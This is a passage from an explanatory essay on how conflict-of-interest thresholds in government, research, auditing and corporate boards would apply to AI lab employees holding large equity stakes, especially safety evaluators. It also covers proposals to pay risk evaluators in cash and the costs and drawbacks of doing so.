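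Tomas would face stricter treatment as a part-time government adviser. If he joins an advisory committee as a special government employee, section 208 bars him from working on a safety rule for frontier developers, because his stake is 400 times the $25,000 exemption. The agency could grant him a waiver if its need for his knowledge outweighed the conflict. It could also avoid the problem by appointing him as an industry representative.

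An accounting firm could not put him on Anthropic's audit team while he owned even a single share. Selling everything would take time, because the restrictions on staff sales also cover former employees. Unless Anthropic released him from them, he could not join the team until well into 2027.

If the firm audited Anthropic's safety practices instead of its accounts, the SEC's independence rule would not by itself stop Tomas from taking part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would bar lead auditors from holding any direct equity in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. Tomas could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. A lead auditor could get around such a rule by acting as a front while a subcontractor with stock does the real work. The proposal suggests that making lead auditors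 sign their findings might help prevent this.

Finally, Anthropic's shareholders or its trust could elect Tomas to the board. The company would have to publish the size of his holding, and he would have to report his trades within two business days. Because he used to work there, Nasdaq's rules would stop the board from calling him independent for three years. After that, owning the stock would not prevent it from doing so. He could vote on whether to delay a model, and investors might prefer him to own more stock.

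The same $10 million stake is therefore prohibited in one role, welcomed in another and need not be disclosed in a third. None of the five sets of rules is meant to protect the public from AI.

### How a listing can loosen the rules

Several of the rules are stricter about unlisted stock than listed stock, so when Anthropic listed in November 2026, a small holding could rise in value but no longer carry any duties. The next table compares the offer price with the $25.91 at which the Amodeis sold some shares in April 2026.

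| Holding | Value in April | Value at the listing | Person | Duty in April | Duty at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 shares | $1,555 | $4,980 | University investigator on a related health grant | Disclose | None |
| 180 shares | $4,664 | $14,940 | Official handling a contract with Anthropic | Recusal or a waiver | None |
| 602 shares | $15,598 | $49,966 | Outside doctor in a clinical trial sponsored by Anthropic | Sponsor discloses | None |

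All three holdings more than tripled in value. The examples assume that the person has no other relevant stock or payments and that Anthropic did not award the doctor the shares as pay for the trial.

The difference is reasonable because an unlisted company has no market price to compare with a threshold, and a few hundred dollars of stock in a small start-up can become very valuable if one study goes well. These reasons apply less to OpenAI than to a ten-person biotechnology firm. OpenAI's stock has had a known price in every tender offer, so a $1,000 holding is easier to value than one in most start-ups, and a single study is unlikely to multiply its value.

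The looser tests make no difference to a typical lab employee, whose $10 million is far over the limit before and after a listing. A listing does make the stake easier to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that former staff of private labs find it hard to sell their stock at short notice, which is an obstacle to any rule that requires them to own none. Anthropic's listing will remove most of that obstacle once the selling restrictions end, while former OpenAI staff still have to wait for a tender offer or find a private buyer.

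A stock market listing also adds some duties, such as public reports of insiders' trades, but these apply to only a few of the people who judge whether Anthropic's models are safe.

### The argument about AI labs

The argument for requiring lab staff to disclose their stakes or recuse themselves starts with federal rules, which treat a few thousand dollars as enough reason to check a researcher's or official's judgement. Lab staff hold hundreds or thousands of times as much, and some of them make judgements that matter at least as much to the public. By this argument, someone should check those judgements, or people without a stake should make them.

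*Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the second and third steps to AI labs. It argues that nearly all staff, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. As a result, "roughly everyone within these companies charged with sounding the alarm" could lose a lot of money by doing so. The essay calls this an "extreme conflict of interest" and proposes paying these people in cash, which it presents as more drastic than disclosure but less disruptive than recusal.

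William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, comes closer to calling for recusal in *Principles for the AGI Race*. One of his conditions for a high-risk decision is to "have people without a conflict of interest involved", which is a weaker demand than removing everyone who has a stake.

Neither the essay nor Saunders mentions a dollar threshold in these proposals. The comparison with research and government rules adds a benchmark to their case, but the case doesn't depend on it, because someone who rejects the $5,000 threshold could still worry about a $10 million stake.

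*Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has reportedly expressed concern that AI workers put money before mission, and that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question is a weak safeguard because any candidate can guess the right answer.

### Whether the employer's name is enough

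People expect professors and federal officials, but not a company's own employees, to be neutral about the company. One could argue that conflict-of-interest rules exist to protect that expectation and therefore have no place inside a lab.

This reply works well when an employee is promoting a product. It is weaker when the employee reports that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, because readers take that as a technical finding and usually can't repeat the test. Companies sometimes encourage readers to treat such reports as technical findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a company may call its internal audit team "independent" because the team is separate from product staff, but says this separation is too weak for outsiders to rely on.

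Staff also sometimes judge other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. A tester with $10 million of Anthropic stock might gain if a test embarrassed OpenAI, but a reader who knew only that an outside team had done the testing could assume the tester had no stake in the result. The tester might also go easy on OpenAI in the hope that OpenAI would do the same for Anthropic.

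An author's printed affiliation, such as "Anthropic", suggests a financial interest but doesn't show its size. It would mislead a reader about Altman, who says he has no stake in OpenAI. It also doesn't show stakes in other companies. For example, Jacob Coxon had OpenAI stock while he worked at Anthropic. The health department still relied partly on the idea that an affiliation discloses the interest when it exempted equity in an investigator's own company.

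Some authors in the field already disclose more. The disclosure statement in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, names three people who work for the security firm Irregular and identifies two of them, co-founders Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, as equity holders. It then lists the paper's recommendations that could expand the market for Irregular's services, such as auditing protocols for AI companies. It doesn't give the value of the equity, but readers can see which recommendations to treat with care. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates AI developers on how much they disclose, reports its team's past work for the companies it rates and deliberately uses a broad definition of a conflict.

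A lab could copy this with very little effort. It could state in its safety reports, for instance, that the people who approved the conclusions each hold between $2 million and $300 million of stock. Staff would reasonably object to being named beside those amounts, since publishing that someone has $100 million can put them at risk of theft or worse. A range for the whole team would protect them and still give readers most of the information they need.

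### What a ratio of thousands can show

A threshold is the dollar amount at which someone has to review a financial interest, and it does not measure bias. The ratio of 8,800 therefore can't show that an average Anthropic employee is biased, let alone 8,800 times as biased as a professor with $5,000 of stock.

This objection is correct, but it weakens the case for recusal more than the case for disclosure. If a threshold is meant to prompt a review, a $10 million stake clearly warrants one. Whether the person should then step aside depends on the work and the alternatives, and a university would decide it on that basis. Section 208 is the exception because it makes recusal the default.

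Another reason for caution is that money probably has less effect per dollar as the amount grows. Suppose two people each have $500,000 of other wealth, and one owns $5,000 of a lab's stock while the other owns $10 million. If a bad safety result cuts the share price by 20%, the first loses $1,000, or 0.2% of their total wealth, and the second loses $2 million, or 19%. The second loss is 2,000 times as large in dollars but only about 100 times as large as a share of wealth.

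If the influence of money depends on its share of a person's wealth, the headline ratio exaggerates the difference about twentyfold in this example, though the remaining hundredfold difference is still large. A large stake may also have less influence on someone who is already rich. A founder with $20 billion would lose $4 billion from the same fall without having to change how they live.

A researcher at the bottom of OpenAI's reported salary range, $245,000 a year, earns $5,000 in about a week and would need about 41 years to earn $10 million. At the top of the range, $685,000 a year, earning $10 million would still take nearly 15 years.

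Auditing already uses a relative threshold. An audit firm's independence comes into question when one client supplies too much of its income, and *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the usual limit as 10% or 15% of annual fees. A percentage rule for staff stakes would easily catch the person in the example whose $10 million of stock in one lab is 95% of their wealth. But it could miss a billionaire with $50 million of the same stock, so there is a case for using both percentage and dollar thresholds.

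These calculations don't measure how equity affects a safety tester's conclusions. That would take evidence about testers, such as whether those with larger stakes rate the same results as less worrying. Testers' own reports can't settle the question, because someone can sincerely believe money doesn't affect them and be wrong.

### What owners lose in a disaster

An employee with stock loses money if the company's model causes a disaster. Nolan quotes an Anthropic spokesperson describing a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company can succeed commercially and push its competitors to be careful too. If that is right, employees with stock have a financial reason to be careful.

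Owning stock gives staff some reason to be cautious. In the earlier example, a release would either raise the share price by 10% or destroy the company. An owner who cared only about the stock's average value would favour releasing if the chance of an accident was below about 9%. This break-even point is the same for $5,000 of stock as for $10 million.

Most people dislike risk, so a large stake restrains them more than a small one. Suppose someone has $10 million of stock and $500,000 of other wealth, and considers halving their wealth as bad as doubling it is good. Their break-even chance drops to about 3%, and they would be more careful with the company than an investor who had only a small fraction of their money in it. But if the accident could kill large numbers of people, outsiders would want the chance to be far lower than 3%, and the share price gives staff no incentive to be that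 careful.

Employees might die in the same disaster, and many of them have thought about that more than most people. The risk gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they would have that reason even if they owned no stock.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, and it reports that safeguards against model theft delayed frontier training by more than a month, according to EconoTimes. The warning is evidence that safety can cost the company money, at least over the period in which staff decide whether to sell their shares. The delay suggests that a company where many staff own stock will still sometimes accept slower progress for safety.

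### Paying evaluators in cash

A commenter on the LessWrong essay objected for a different reason, arguing that evaluators should have as much to lose as their colleagues. When someone with $10 million of stock calls for a delay that will cut its value, the others know the warning is sincere. Colleagues may also see evaluators who are paid the same way as part of the team, and may be more willing to act on their bad news.

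Another commenter replied that a company should act on a risk estimate because it is accurate, and that if its decision depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management system is broken. The first commenter agreed but doubted that any lab's system would be that good. Even so, they concluded that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

Another weakness of the costly-signal argument is that equity makes an evaluator's reassurances less believable, even though it makes their warnings more believable. The public mostly hears reassurances from evaluators, because most models are released. The balance may be different inside the company, because colleagues can see which warnings an evaluator has chosen to make.

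Cost was a more practical worry in 2024. One commenter estimated that labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would therefore take an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. Replacing evaluators' stock with cash now looks easily affordable for Anthropic. If it had 100 evaluators and gave each of them $1.5 million a year in cash instead of stock, it would spend $150 million a year. Mowshowitz finds that the company has $131 billion on hand, nearly 900 times as much.

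An evaluator paid cash equal to a stock award's value on the grant date would earn less than colleagues with stock if the share price tripled. Such an evaluator would have missed most of the gains that made the median stake $10 million. Good people might avoid the job or leave it for one that included stock. The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, and moving between teams would become harder. One suggestion in the comments was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be both safe and hugely beneficial, though somebody would have to decide when that had happened.

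Outside evaluators raise a similar problem, because many of the people who can do the work used to work at a lab. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, concludes that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would probably be "both impractical and undesirable". Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, and rotating evaluators means that each new one has to learn the company's systems. The paper instead recommends disclosing conflicts and managing them proportionately. It also recommends that evaluators avoid payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome, a description that fits stock in the developer fairly well.

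Strict rules can also require people to give up a lot of money for a job that isn't guaranteed. Collin Burns gave up Anthropic stock to lead the government's AI testing centre, but the Commerce Department chose someone else while he was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The next candidate with $10 million at stake may be more hesitant to take such a job.

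### Judgements where the stake matters most

Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees never make decisions like those of an auditor or regulator. The comparison with conflict-of-interest thresholds matters little for an engineer who makes the company's software run faster, however much stock they have. It matters more when an employee's judgement replaces one that outsiders would otherwise want to make themselves.

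The conflict of interest is clearest when staff decide whether a model is safe to release. If a delay would cut the share price by 10%, an evaluator with the median stake of $10 million would lose $1 million by recommending one, and a senior colleague with $100 million of stock would lose $10 million. A university investigator with $5,001 of the same stock would lose about $500, and would have to disclose the holding if it related to their research.

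The person with the final say may not be the one who holds stock. *Principles for the AGI Race* describes the safety framework that OpenAI was adopting during Saunders' time there. A Safety Advisory Group advised on whether a model was safe enough to deploy, but the chief executive, Altman, could overrule it. A threshold for company stock would therefore have covered the advisers but not Altman.

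Equity also gives an employer leverage over people who disagree with it. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the advisory group and then silenced them with the exit agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. The company has since taken steps to undo that agreement. Unvested stock gives an employer similar leverage without any special agreement.

Federal conflict-of-interest rules usually count a spouse's holdings as well. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired the husband of its president, Daniela Amodei, to work on AI safety and responsible scaling. If he were a federal official, section 208 would treat her stake of about $20 billion as his. The size of that stake is not evidence about the quality of his work.

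Testimony on regulation is a second strong case. Suppose a bill would lower a lab's share price by 5%. A researcher with $10 million of the lab's stock who tells legislators that the bill is unnecessary would avoid a $500,000 loss if they rejected it. An official drafting an equivalent federal rule could not own more than $25,000 of the stock without a waiver. The witness has much less power than the official, and legislators can ask about the stock, so disclosure seems enough.

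Disclosure matters more for a safety researcher than for a lab's chief executive because legislators may take the researcher for an independent expert. The same reason applies on advisory committees. Written submissions fall somewhere in between. Saunders criticises a letter in which Anthropic's policy staff opposed a new state oversight body proposed in SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. The legislature removed the body from the bill. The letter plainly came from the company. There is no evidence that anyone's equity shaped the letter, and critics of the oversight body had other reasons to doubt the body.

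Published estimates of AI risk are the hardest case because it isn't obvious which way a financial stake would bias them. Low estimates could help a lab avoid regulation and sell its products, while high ones could attract investors by making the technology sound powerful. Many readers suspect the second motive when a lab warns about extinction. Coxon anticipated this suspicion in his resignation post, which Axios quotes, and wrote that colleagues' fears were "not a marketing stunt". He had given up his unvested Anthropic equity to leave.

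Readers had a reason to believe him that they would not have had if a colleague with $44 million of stock had written the same words. That colleague might be just as sincere, but could show it only by disclosing the stake or giving it up.
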